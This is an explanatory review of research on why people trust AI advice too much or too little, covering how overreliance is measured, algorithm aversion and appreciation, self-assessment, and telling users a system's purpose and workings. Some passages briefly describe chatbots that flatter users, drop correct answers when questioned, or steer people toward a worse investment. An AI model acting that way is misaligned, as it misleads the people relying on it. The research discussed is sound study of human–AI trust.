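# Why people trust AI systems too much or too little

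## What counts as trusting an AI system too much or too little?

People now take advice from AI systems about symptoms, contracts, computer code and homework, and some of that advice is wrong. Researchers who study trust in AI look at how people decide whether to follow it. The field grew out of work on autopilots and factory controls, and researchers have repeatedly found that people accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. They disagree about the causes, partly because they count errors differently, so two experimenters can report quite different error rates for the same choices.

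### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

The word "trust" can mean either believing in a system or acting on its output. Many researchers now separate the two, and the definition they most often use comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how people deal with machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Trust leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on a system they trust. A person with no alternative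 may also rely on a system they distrust.

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude, but measuring reliance requires observing what people do. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) uses two experiments from 2019 to show how researchers confuse the two. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and reported that explanations raised their trust in the AI, but had measured how often people followed its predictions. Cheng and colleagues asked people to make sense of a university admissions algorithm and reported, based on a survey, that explanations left trust unchanged. The two results may not conflict, since the first concerns reliance and the second concerns trust.

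When researchers measure both trust and reliance, the two often don't match. In a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, cited by Scharowski and colleagues, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on any of them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on AI advice about food, trust ratings did not correlate significantly with following the AI's overall recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. People with higher trust did accept more wrong advice on one part of the task, finding the source of carbohydrate in a meal. Interviews suggest that the gap persists with newer systems. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to invent facts, but they used it heavily. Although they trusted human experts more, they turned to them less, partly because asking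 a person had social drawbacks.

A positive correlation between trust and agreement can also mislead. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, people who reported more trust agreed with the AI more often (r = .425), and trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But the three groups in the experiment saw different kinds of explanation or none, and within each group the correlation was negative (−.35 in two groups and a statistically insignificant −.17 in the third). The overall correlation seems to come from differences between the groups, so it gives little reason to think that the more trusting people within a group followed more advice.

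Trust ratings look much more closely linked to people's choices when researchers ask about trust just before each choice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people 30 problems in a row with advice from a simulated AI. After each problem, they told people the right answer and had them rate their trust in the AI on an 11-point scale. The higher the rating, the more often people switched from their own answer to the AI's on the next problem, with correlations between .80 and .95 across three versions of the task. Those correlations compare averages at each trust level, which removes most of the variation between people and questions, so the raw rates are more informative. Medical doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, so they rejected most wrong diagnoses even when their trust was high.

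Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is for the task. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this level overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust. They add two requirements. Trust should change in proportion to the system's ability, so a large drop in ability should lead to a large drop in trust. It should also be specific. For example, someone may reasonably trust a chatbot to tidy a paragraph but distrust its list of references. Calibration concerns average reliability, so a person who knows that a system errs one time in five can't tell from that which answers are wrong.

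### How researchers count reliance

When a person gives the same answer as the AI, the advice may have changed their mind, or they may already have held that view. To find out which, most experimenters use a two-stage design, in which people answer alone, then see the advice and answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that scored people's behaviour against the correctness of the advice. Twenty used this design, and four, including some of those twenty, showed the advice together with the question.

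If a study records each person's first answer before showing them the AI's, researchers can calculate three rates. All three use only the questions on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

- **Switch rate** = times the person changes to the AI's answer ÷ times their first answer differed from the AI's
- **Overreliance** = times the person changes to a wrong AI answer ÷ times their first answer differed from a wrong AI answer
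- **Underreliance** = times the person refuses a right AI answer ÷ times their first answer differed from a right AI answer

When the answer is a number, such as a price, researchers often use the "weight of advice" instead. This is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who guesses 200, receives advice of 300 and settles on 250 has a weight of one half.

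An invented example shows how the three rates work. A user answers 100 questions with two options each. The AI is right on 80 of them and the user, working alone, on 60. They disagree on 50 questions, of which the AI is right on 35 and the user on 15. After seeing the AI's advice, the user switches to its answer on 28 of the 35 and on 9 of the 15. The user never abandons an answer that the AI shares, an assumption close to what Srinivasan and Thomason observed. The 100 questions then fall into six groups.

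| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Questions | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 45 | No evidence on reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | No evidence on reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 28 | Good switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 7 | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Good refusal |

The switch rate is 37 out of 50, or 74%. Overreliance is 9 out of 15, or 60%, and underreliance is 7 out of 35, or 20%.

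### Why plain agreement misleads

Many studies use a simpler method and count every final answer that matches a wrong AI answer as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis found some version of this approach in 10 of their 22 studies. In the example, the AI is wrong on 20 questions and the user's final answer matches it on 14 of them, so this method gives a higher overreliance rate of 70%. Those 14 are the 9 bad switches and the 5 questions that both got wrong from the start. On those 5, the user chose the wrong answer before seeing any advice and would presumably have given it without the AI. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) both make this objection, and the second argues more strictly that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice match.

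The distortion grows when people and AI make the same mistakes. Suppose the user and the AI share 10 wrong answers instead of 5, their overall scores stay the same, and the user still accepts 60% of the wrong advice that contradicts them. The user's rate of agreement with the AI's wrong answers rises to 80%, even though they treat advice as before. The same method also understates underreliance. In the original example, the user rejects 7 of the AI's 80 right answers, so underreliance appears to be only 9%. This is because the method counts the 45 right answers the user already had as good use of the AI.

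Researchers who look only at disagreements still use different definitions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts overreliance only when people who were right adopt a wrong answer. This restriction matters only when there are more than two options, because with two, anyone who disagrees with a wrong AI must be right. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study chose among four diagnoses, so a doctor could switch from one wrong diagnosis to another. Srinivasan and Thomason count that as overreliance, but *AI, Take the Wheel* would not.

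This makes headline figures risky to compare. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice about 40% of the time, with or without explanations, so they let roughly 60% of it stand. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, overreliance rose to just over 10% when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer. The studies differed in their participants, tasks and counting methods, and it's impossible to tell from the two numbers alone how much each difference contributed to the gap.

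### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Telling the user in the worked example to trust the AI less would be bad advice, even though the user's overreliance rate is three times the underreliance rate. The user finished with 34 right answers on the 50 disagreements, compared with 35 for always following the AI and 15 for never following it. The AI is right in 70% of disagreements, so a user who cannot tell good advice from bad does best by always following the AI, which gives an overreliance rate of 100%.

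The user had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, accepting 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong. Someone who switched just as often but at random could expect about 30 right answers, and the user got four more. That shows real skill, but the user would have scored higher by always accepting the advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, treat this pattern as a contradiction in the usual definitions. A person who scores higher with the AI's help than without it, but lower than the AI alone, seems to have relied on it too little, yet counting the errors suggests overreliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission test questions with AI advice. The participants relied on the AI somewhat more than was best, but this lowered their performance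 only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions, a failure of discernment, which needs to be measured separately.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, go further and object to grading reliance by its outcome. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person is sensible to follow the AI, yet doing so counts as a mistake under the usual definition on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. In another example, two loan applicants have identical files and the AI makes the same prediction for both. One repays and the other defaults, so following the AI was "appropriate" once and "inappropriate" once, although no one could have told the two cases apart beforehand. Fok and Weld would instead grade the strategy, counting reliance as appropriate when the person had reason to expect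 the AI to do better than they would, given what they could know at the time.

That standard is fairer to the user but harder to apply, because someone has to decide what the person could have known. Fok and Weld also admit that people who misjudge their own accuracy can follow the strategy and still do badly. The arithmetic above assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is doubtful in medicine, where talking a doctor out of a correct diagnosis may do more harm than leaving a wrong one in place. A high overreliance rate does not prove that a person reasoned well. Someone who accepts everything without thinking would show the same 100% with an AI that was right half the time. The rate measures how often people accept wrong advice, but whether they had good grounds for accepting it depends on what they knew about the AI and about themselves, and on whether they could have checked.

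### From autopilots to chatbots

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse". They traced much disuse to false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. If a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and the alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights, about ten alarms in eleven are false, and crews learn to ignore them. Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people left to run it, and argued that it encourages both misuse and disuse.

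Lee and See give examples of both too much and too little trust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

The literature on AI still uses two older terms, which describe how people behave but do not explain why. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it, which can lead a person to carry out a wrong instruction. Complacency occurs when people stop checking a machine because they assume that it is working, so they may miss a fault that it never reported. Experiments in which people accept or reject an AI's advice capture errors from automation bias far better than errors from complacency.

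*Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) reviewed about 60 papers on AI advice and defined overreliance as accepting incorrect AI outputs. This worried Passi and Vorvoreanu because policymakers were counting on human overseers as the last line of defence against AI failures, and overseers who accept incorrect outputs don't stop those failures.

The definition is harder to apply to chatbots. A follow-up review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024), pointed out that most, if not all, studies assume a known correct answer and advice that is either wholly right or wholly wrong. A chatbot's travel plan or legal summary may be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth, and marketing copy may have no correct answer to compare it with. The language models of that period also gave different answers to the same prompt, and when a user asked whether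 they were sure, they would often apologise and abandon a correct reply. A careful user who questioned an answer could therefore end up worse informed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) widens the definition to include handing over decisions that a person should have kept. Someone who does this may never form a first answer to compare with the final one, so the three rates cannot capture this kind of reliance.

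### The candidate causes

There are several competing explanations for misplaced trust in AI. People may lean on AI because the task is hard or because checking takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats the decision to check as weighing that effort against the benefits. People may misjudge their own ability. They may know too little about what a system is for, how it works or how often it is right, the three kinds of information that Lee and See thought trust should rest on. They may never learn the correct answer, and so have no way to revise a first impression. An assistant's fluent, confident writing may persuade them more than its accuracy warrants. Experimenters may also produce some of the overreliance themselves through the tasks and advice they choose. The right remedy depends on the cause.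 Making people pause before they answer may help those who have stopped checking, but it does little for those who lack the knowledge to check. Accuracy figures can correct a wrong impression of the system, but they don't help someone who already knows them and cannot spot the errors. A remedy for the wrong cause can also do harm. Passi and colleagues cite evidence that people found even explanations with contradictions and fabrications convincing, and that their accuracy fell substantially as a result.

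## What beliefs about AI and about themselves do people start with?

People have opinions about AI and about their own ability before they use any particular system. If either opinion is wrong, they may misjudge the system's advice from the start. The two best-known experiments on these starting beliefs seem to contradict each other. One found that people avoid algorithms that predict better than humans do, and the other found that people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

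### Losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could earn money for accurate predictions. In the first, 361 people read the application details of business school students and predicted how well each had done on the course. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the paid round, the experimenters randomly divided people into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off they were, another saw the model's predictions and errors, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's.

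People who had seen the model's predictions chose it less often, even though it was the better forecaster. Human predictions had 15–29% more error than the model's on the student task, and 90–97% more on a second task about air passenger numbers in US states. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of predictions before choosing. Of these, 83% saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing a human's errors, which were usually larger, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

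The confidence ratings show the same imbalance. In the first study, people in the control group rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.49 for people who had seen only the model's results. The control group rated confidence in their own predictions at 2.70, compared with 2.47 for people who had seen only their own results. This second difference was not statistically significant.

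People may count a machine's errors more heavily than a person's because they tend to assume that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from their mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found this assumption in seven preregistered studies, and they suggest telling people when an algorithm does learn. The assumption may be fair for a fixed statistical formula, but a formula that never improves is still the better choice if its errors are already smaller than a person's.

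### Preferring an algorithm to another person

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave everyone the same advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Half were told the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the "algorithm" averaged other people's guesses. Logg and colleagues repeated the comparison with predictions about pop chart positions and about how one stranger would rate another's attractiveness, humor and company. Each time, people gave the advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

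| Task | Weight of advice, "algorithm" label | Weight of advice, "people" label |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song chart positions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. When people guessed a man's weight, the advice was so close to the true 164 pounds that they would have done best to adopt it almost completely, but on average they moved less than halfway towards it. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told one group that their advice came from one randomly chosen person and another group that it came from an algorithm using the estimates of 314 people. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the best weight is about 0.5 for one other person's guess and close to 1 for an average of 314. People gave the single person's advice 0.24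 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they favoured the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for its advice.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Logg's and Dietvorst's experiments largely agree about people's starting beliefs. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it to the human or were about evenly split. The aversion in Dietvorst's studies developed once people had watched the model err. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the romantic attraction experiment, and on average they wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

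Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues used the air passenger task from Dietvorst's studies and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was almost identical in the two groups, at 3.80 and 3.72 out of 5. People will therefore appear more averse to an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment than when it is a stranger's, even if they think equally well of the algorithm in both cases.

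A third difference is how objective the task seems. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with over 56,000 participants. In one, online ads for financial advice had similar click rates for a human adviser (1.8%) and an algorithm (1.6%), but the rates for dating advice were 2.1% and 0.5%. The effect depends partly on how people think about a task. When Castelo and colleagues described share prices as driven by feelings and intuition instead of numerical indicators, reliance on an algorithm's forecast fell from 0.41 to 0.22. The drop nearly disappeared when people first read that algorithms could create art and music and understand emotions. In a separate test on Facebook, described in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, people clicked more often on an ad for algorithmic dating advice if it said that objective data was the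 best way to choose a partner.

Logg's romantic attraction result doesn't fit well with this, since people gave the algorithm more weight on a task that seems about as subjective as dating advice. Differences in study design could explain this. Logg's participants had to predict a number on a 100-point scale, which may have made the task feel like measurement, and the human advice came from 48 ordinary people. Castelo and colleagues asked whether people would seek advice about their own love lives from an algorithm or a human adviser.

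All of those experiments used statistical models or simple averages. More recent work on starting beliefs gives mixed results. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economics questions, and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. The participants did not systematically favour the human answers. But in the field experiment *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), customers of a European savings bank who were investing their own money followed advice more closely when it came from a human adviser working with an AI than from an AI alone, especially for risky investments.

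People now tend to start with a high opinion of chatbots. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic (too eager to please). Donations did not differ across the three groups, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust would matter for a decision that advice does affect. It may matter a good deal on questions with right answers, since the assistants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) were already persuasive on the first question.

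### Following AI advice against the evidence

In Logg's weight-guessing experiment, favouring the algorithm made people more accurate because the advice was nearly perfect. The same preference can do harm when the advice is bad. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) tested this with a money game in *Trust and reliance on AI*, using a design they had described in a conference abstract, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023). Each round, players meet a new partner and decide whether to keep their money or send all of it to the partner. The experimenters triple any money sent, and the partner either returns half or keeps everything. A player who sends 10 coins therefore gets back 15 from a trustworthy partner and nothing from an untrustworthy one. In one round, the player receives advice based on the partner's past decisions, labelled as coming from either an AI or an expert.

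Klingbeil and colleagues found that people playing a game overrelied on advice merely because they knew an AI had produced it. They followed it even when it contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment. This often left them worse off and had undesired effects on other people. The players had received no earlier advice in the game, so they can't have been responding to a good track record there. But no answer in the game is certain in advance. The experimenters judged whether advice was counterintuitive by using players' stated intuitions and the choices of a control group that had the same information but no advice. A player who believed that an AI reads patterns of behaviour better than people do might have had a reason to defer, though a mistaken one.

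*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) links such beliefs more directly to overreliance, through an experiment on lie detection. Participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was telling the truth, with help from AI advisers of differing quality. When they used a poor adviser without knowing it was poor, they did worse than they would have alone, partly because of what they expected AI to be able to do.

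### Overrating and underrating oneself

A person can judge an AI's accuracy correctly and still rely on it too little because they overestimate their own. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time. If the person knows the AI's accuracy but believes their own is 90%, and follows whichever source they think is better, they will reject the AI's advice whenever the two disagree. Their choice depends on the gap between the ability they attribute to the AI and the ability they attribute to themselves. Someone who underrates themselves makes the opposite error and defers to a system that is less accurate than they are.

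One of Dietvorst's studies comes close to testing this directly, because it changed people's confidence in themselves while barely changing their confidence in the model. All 206 participants saw the model's practice predictions alongside their own. The experimenters then paid some of them for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the right answer, and held the rest to one of two stricter standards. The group with the lenient standard was more confident in its own predictions (3.20 out of 5, against 2.67) and about as confident in the model's (2.84 against 2.73). Although the model's predictions were more accurate, this group chose the model less often than the stricter groups did, but the difference from one of them fell just short of statistical significance.

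Beliefs about ability don't explain every choice between a model and a human. In the same set of studies, most people who were equally confident in both still bet on the human, particularly after seeing the model perform. Some seem to have needed the model to be clearly better before they would choose it over human judgment.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) looked at the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it. In the study, 249 people answered logical reasoning questions with four options each. They answered each question on their own, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. After the first six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. Those who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated it correctly.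 When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the overestimators changed to the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 58% for accurate estimators.

The way He and colleagues formed the groups could have produced much of the difference, so these numbers support the self-assessment explanation less strongly than they appear to. Participants estimated their score *after* taking the AI's advice, and He and colleagues compared the estimate with the final score. Anyone who rejected good advice ended up with a lower score, so the same estimate was more likely to count as an overestimate. Underreliance may therefore have put people in the overestimating group, rather than overestimation causing underreliance. Another result also suggests this. People who think too highly of themselves should tend to keep their answer when they are right and the AI is wrong, but the overestimators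 did so in only 27% of those cases, compared with 41% for accurate estimators and 67% for people who underestimated their score. These percentages are rough because each person saw only two wrong pieces of advice in that round.

He and colleagues also tried to correct people's views of themselves. Between two rounds of six questions, half the participants took a four-question tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their score and took the tutorial, the average misjudgment fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Their reliance improved much less. Overestimators' accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, which was not statistically significant, and they became somewhat better at accepting correct advice, though not enough to meet the study's strict threshold. Underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%.

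He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the underestimators feel superior to the AI. Chance could also explain much of the change. People who underestimate their score on six questions have often had an unusually good round, and their next score would tend to drop with or without a tutorial. Overestimators' scores would tend to rise for the same reason. Across all participants in the second round, those who had taken the tutorial did not differ significantly from those who hadn't. Still, the experiment shows that people can learn to judge themselves better without getting much better at deciding when to follow advice.

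Later work on chatbots also suggests that both beliefs matter. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 200 people wrote plans for events and could ask an AI for advice. Those who asked tended to have more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. A second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and receiving it in a single session raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. If the two rise together, the difference between them may hardly change.

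Professionals may start with more confidence in their own judgment than other people do. Logg and colleagues asked 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security to make the same estimates and forecasts. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, but the professionals heavily discounted advice from any source. That looks more like attachment to their own judgment than a dislike of algorithms. Discounting the advice also made the professionals less accurate than the public when it came from an algorithm, although that comparison rests on three forecasts. In one of them the advice was poor, giving a 12% chance to an event that then happened.

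### Knowing a little about AI

Experience with AI could correct these starting beliefs, but a little experience may make them worse. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants identified aircraft in a military scenario, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to be wary of it, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about the right amount. The results broadly matched these expectations. People with the least experience were slightly more averse to the algorithm, those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and overreliance levelled off among those with the most background.

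Horowitz and Kahn call this a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the same name He and colleagues use for an error with the opposite consequence. People who overrate their skill at a task can be expected to rely on AI too little, while people who overrate their understanding of AI may rely on it too much. One person can make both mistakes, so "overconfidence" alone doesn't predict whether they will rely on AI too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn also didn't assign people different levels of experience with AI. Those who know a lot about it probably differ from those who know little in education, age and work, any of which might affect how they treat advice.

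The same problem affects a newer comparison. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, whereas Logg found that national security professionals discounted all advice. West Point teaches every cadet about working with AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training may have helped, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers (45% of those invited), and their military training may have made the task more familiar. They answered in May 2025, while the public had answered by mid-2023, when chatbots were much newer.

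## What changes when users are told what a system is for and how it works?

Most people know a particular AI system only from a short description, a few tries and the explanations that come with its answers. Lee and See argued in 2004 that people base their trust on such information, and that they trust a system too much or too little when they lack one kind of information and guess at it from another. If that is right, telling users more should help. Later experiments show that describing a system changes how people rate it, but there is much less evidence that it helps them tell the system's good answers from its bad ones.

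### Purpose, process and performance

Lee and See sorted the grounds for trust into three kinds of information. Performance information covers what a system does, including how reliable it has been and which tasks it can handle. Process information covers how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose information covers why it was built and whether the user is using it for that purpose. A lorry driver might know that a satnav is rarely wrong (performance) and that it uses live traffic reports (process), but not that its makers designed it for cars (purpose), and so follow it to a bridge too low for the lorry.

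The three kinds roughly match the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in each other. The match is loosest for purpose. A colleague can be loyal or well-meaning, but the machines Lee and See discussed had no intentions of their own, so Lee and See treated a machine's purpose as its designers' intentions. They still expected people to attribute motives to machines, especially machines that talk.

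People rarely have all three kinds of information, so they infer what they don't know. Someone who sees a machine perform well may conclude that its method is sound, and someone who knows only what a machine is for may assume that it does that job well. In one study that Lee and See cite, people thought a television set described as a specialist, such as one that showed only news, had better content than a general one. In another, by Muir and Moray (1996), operators who had read what an automatic controller was for trusted it highly from the start. These inferences can be wrong, and trust tends to fall when the machine's behaviour contradicts them. Trust based on one kind of information is therefore more easily lost than trust based on several.

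Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely trust tracks changes in a system's ability. Suppose a program that reads handwriting gets 99% of words right in clear scans and 60% in blurred ones. If a user's trust drops only from 8 out of 10 to 7 when the scans are blurred, that trust has poor resolution. Trust can be specific to moments as well as to parts of a system. For example, someone might trust a weather forecast less when a storm is changing course, which Lee and See call temporal specificity.

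People can trust one automated system less without losing trust in others like it. In experiments with simulated industrial plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Information about a system's limits can also help when people can act on it. Pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was only partly reliable divided their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data. Air traffic controllers trusted their decision aids more appropriately after training on how the aids' reliability varied with the situation.

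Lee and See therefore advised designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust, to show a system's purpose and past performance, and to reveal the intermediate steps behind its output. They suggested that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be better if its users could understand it. But they did not think information was enough, because people also judge machines by their reputation, by the category they seem to fit and by how they feel about them. For example, false alarms normally slow people's responses to later warnings, but in one experiment a false rumour that such alarms were less frequent than they were cancelled the delay.

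### Measuring what people think they know

Researchers have since turned the three kinds of information into questionnaires. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025), used a scale with five statements for each kind. Respondents rate how much they agree that an algorithm is reliable and accurate (performance), that it is used as its creators intended (purpose), and that they understand how it is supposed to work (process).

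In an experiment by Harris and colleagues, 130 people corrected a model's mistakes in labelling animal pictures, with 18 seconds for each set of 15 pictures. Everyone was told that the model had learned to recognise cats and dogs and could not classify other animals. One group saw it make errors only on cats and dogs, while the other saw errors only on different small mammals, such as squirrels. In both groups a yellow border marked each error as a low-confidence answer. People who saw errors on unfamiliar animals gave the model higher process ratings, presumably because its mistakes made sense given what they knew about its training. The groups did not differ in their performance and purpose ratings or in their stated willingness to rely on the model. The group that saw errors on unfamiliar animals corrected errors faster but corrected fewer of them. The two groups were correcting different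 pictures, which might account for some of that gap, but feeling that they understood the model did not make this group better at overseeing it.

The questionnaire's process statements measure whether people feel they understand a system, so someone with a confident but mistaken theory can score as highly as an expert. Its purpose statements cover whether a system does what its creators wanted, but not whether they wanted what is good for the user. A chatbot built to sell overpriced investments could get the highest purpose score because it does what its designer intended. Lee and See's idea of purpose included benevolence, and testing that part requires experiments that change people's beliefs about whose interests a system was built to serve.

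### Telling people what a system is for

Few AI experiments have changed only what people are told about a system's developer, use or motive while keeping its advice identical. One of the closest is by Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. They randomly divided 310 people into three groups and told one group that a mental health chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about its users, and the third that it was trying to manipulate its users. Everyone then talked to a chatbot for about half an hour and rated it. Half of each group used one based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

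MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of the people told that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives. Only 44% of those warned about manipulation believed the warning. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) puts that last figure at 24%, but by either figure most people did not believe the warning. The "caring" group also rated the chatbot's mental health advice higher, and the descriptions had more effect on people who used the GPT-3 version.

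However, people who thought the AI cared about them wrote more warmly, and its replies became warmer in turn, so some of the higher ratings may reflect a more pleasant conversation. The experiment shows that a stated motive changes attitudes, but it can't show whether the motive changes reliance, because there was no correct answer for people to accept or reject.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) measured reliance in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. Its influence was just as strong when participants were told that it belonged to a bank with an interest in their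 choice. Advice from people who were paid to promote a fund also influenced choices, but significantly less.

The results of the two experiments are compatible if learning about an adviser's motive changes what people think of the adviser but doesn't help them judge its advice. A customer who learns that a bank has an interest in the sale still has to compare the funds, and a customer who can do that has little need for the chatbot. The disclosure might have more effect if people could recognise deception, but they often fail to tell a deceptive adviser from a mistaken one. Two experiments on such different tasks can't establish how much it matters to tell people a system's purpose, and neither varied the intended use, such as whether a chatbot was designed for medical questions or for general conversation.

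### Describing how a system works

Users can learn how a system works from a general description before they start, or from explanations of its individual answers. *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality* (Oduor, 2006) is an early test of general descriptions. Participants ran a simulated city and tried to keep its population healthy by adding hospitals, housing and businesses, while an automated aid made suggestions. Some saw the aid's step-by-step procedure as text, some saw it as a diagram, and others didn't see it. Showing the procedure in either format affected both how much participants trusted the aid and how well they did.

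Unlike that aid, whose procedure fitted on a screen, most current AI relies on neural networks too complex to show this way, so researchers describe what goes in, what comes out and where the system tends to fail. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, May 2026) tested descriptions like these. The 418 participants, all in the UK and none recruited for medical expertise, saw 15 pictures of skin lesions that an AI had assessed for melanoma, a skin cancer. Each picture came with a melanoma score, a reliability score showing how closely the case resembled the AI's training data, and a heat map of the areas that had most affected the result. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. They made no diagnosis of their own, so the study measured trust but not reliance.

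Ventura and colleagues told everyone how to read the display and how accurate the system was overall, but varied the rest of the introduction across five groups. The ratings below are on a scale from 0 to 1 and combine two questions, one about trust and one about trustworthiness, which people answered almost identically.

| Group | Extra information at the start | Average trust per case |
|---|---|---|
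| Low information | No example predictions | 0.67 |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions | 0.70 |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions | 0.71 |
| Full disclosure | One of each | 0.71 |
| Limitations | One of each, plus a demonstration that blurring, rotating or brightening a picture can greatly change the result | 0.73 |

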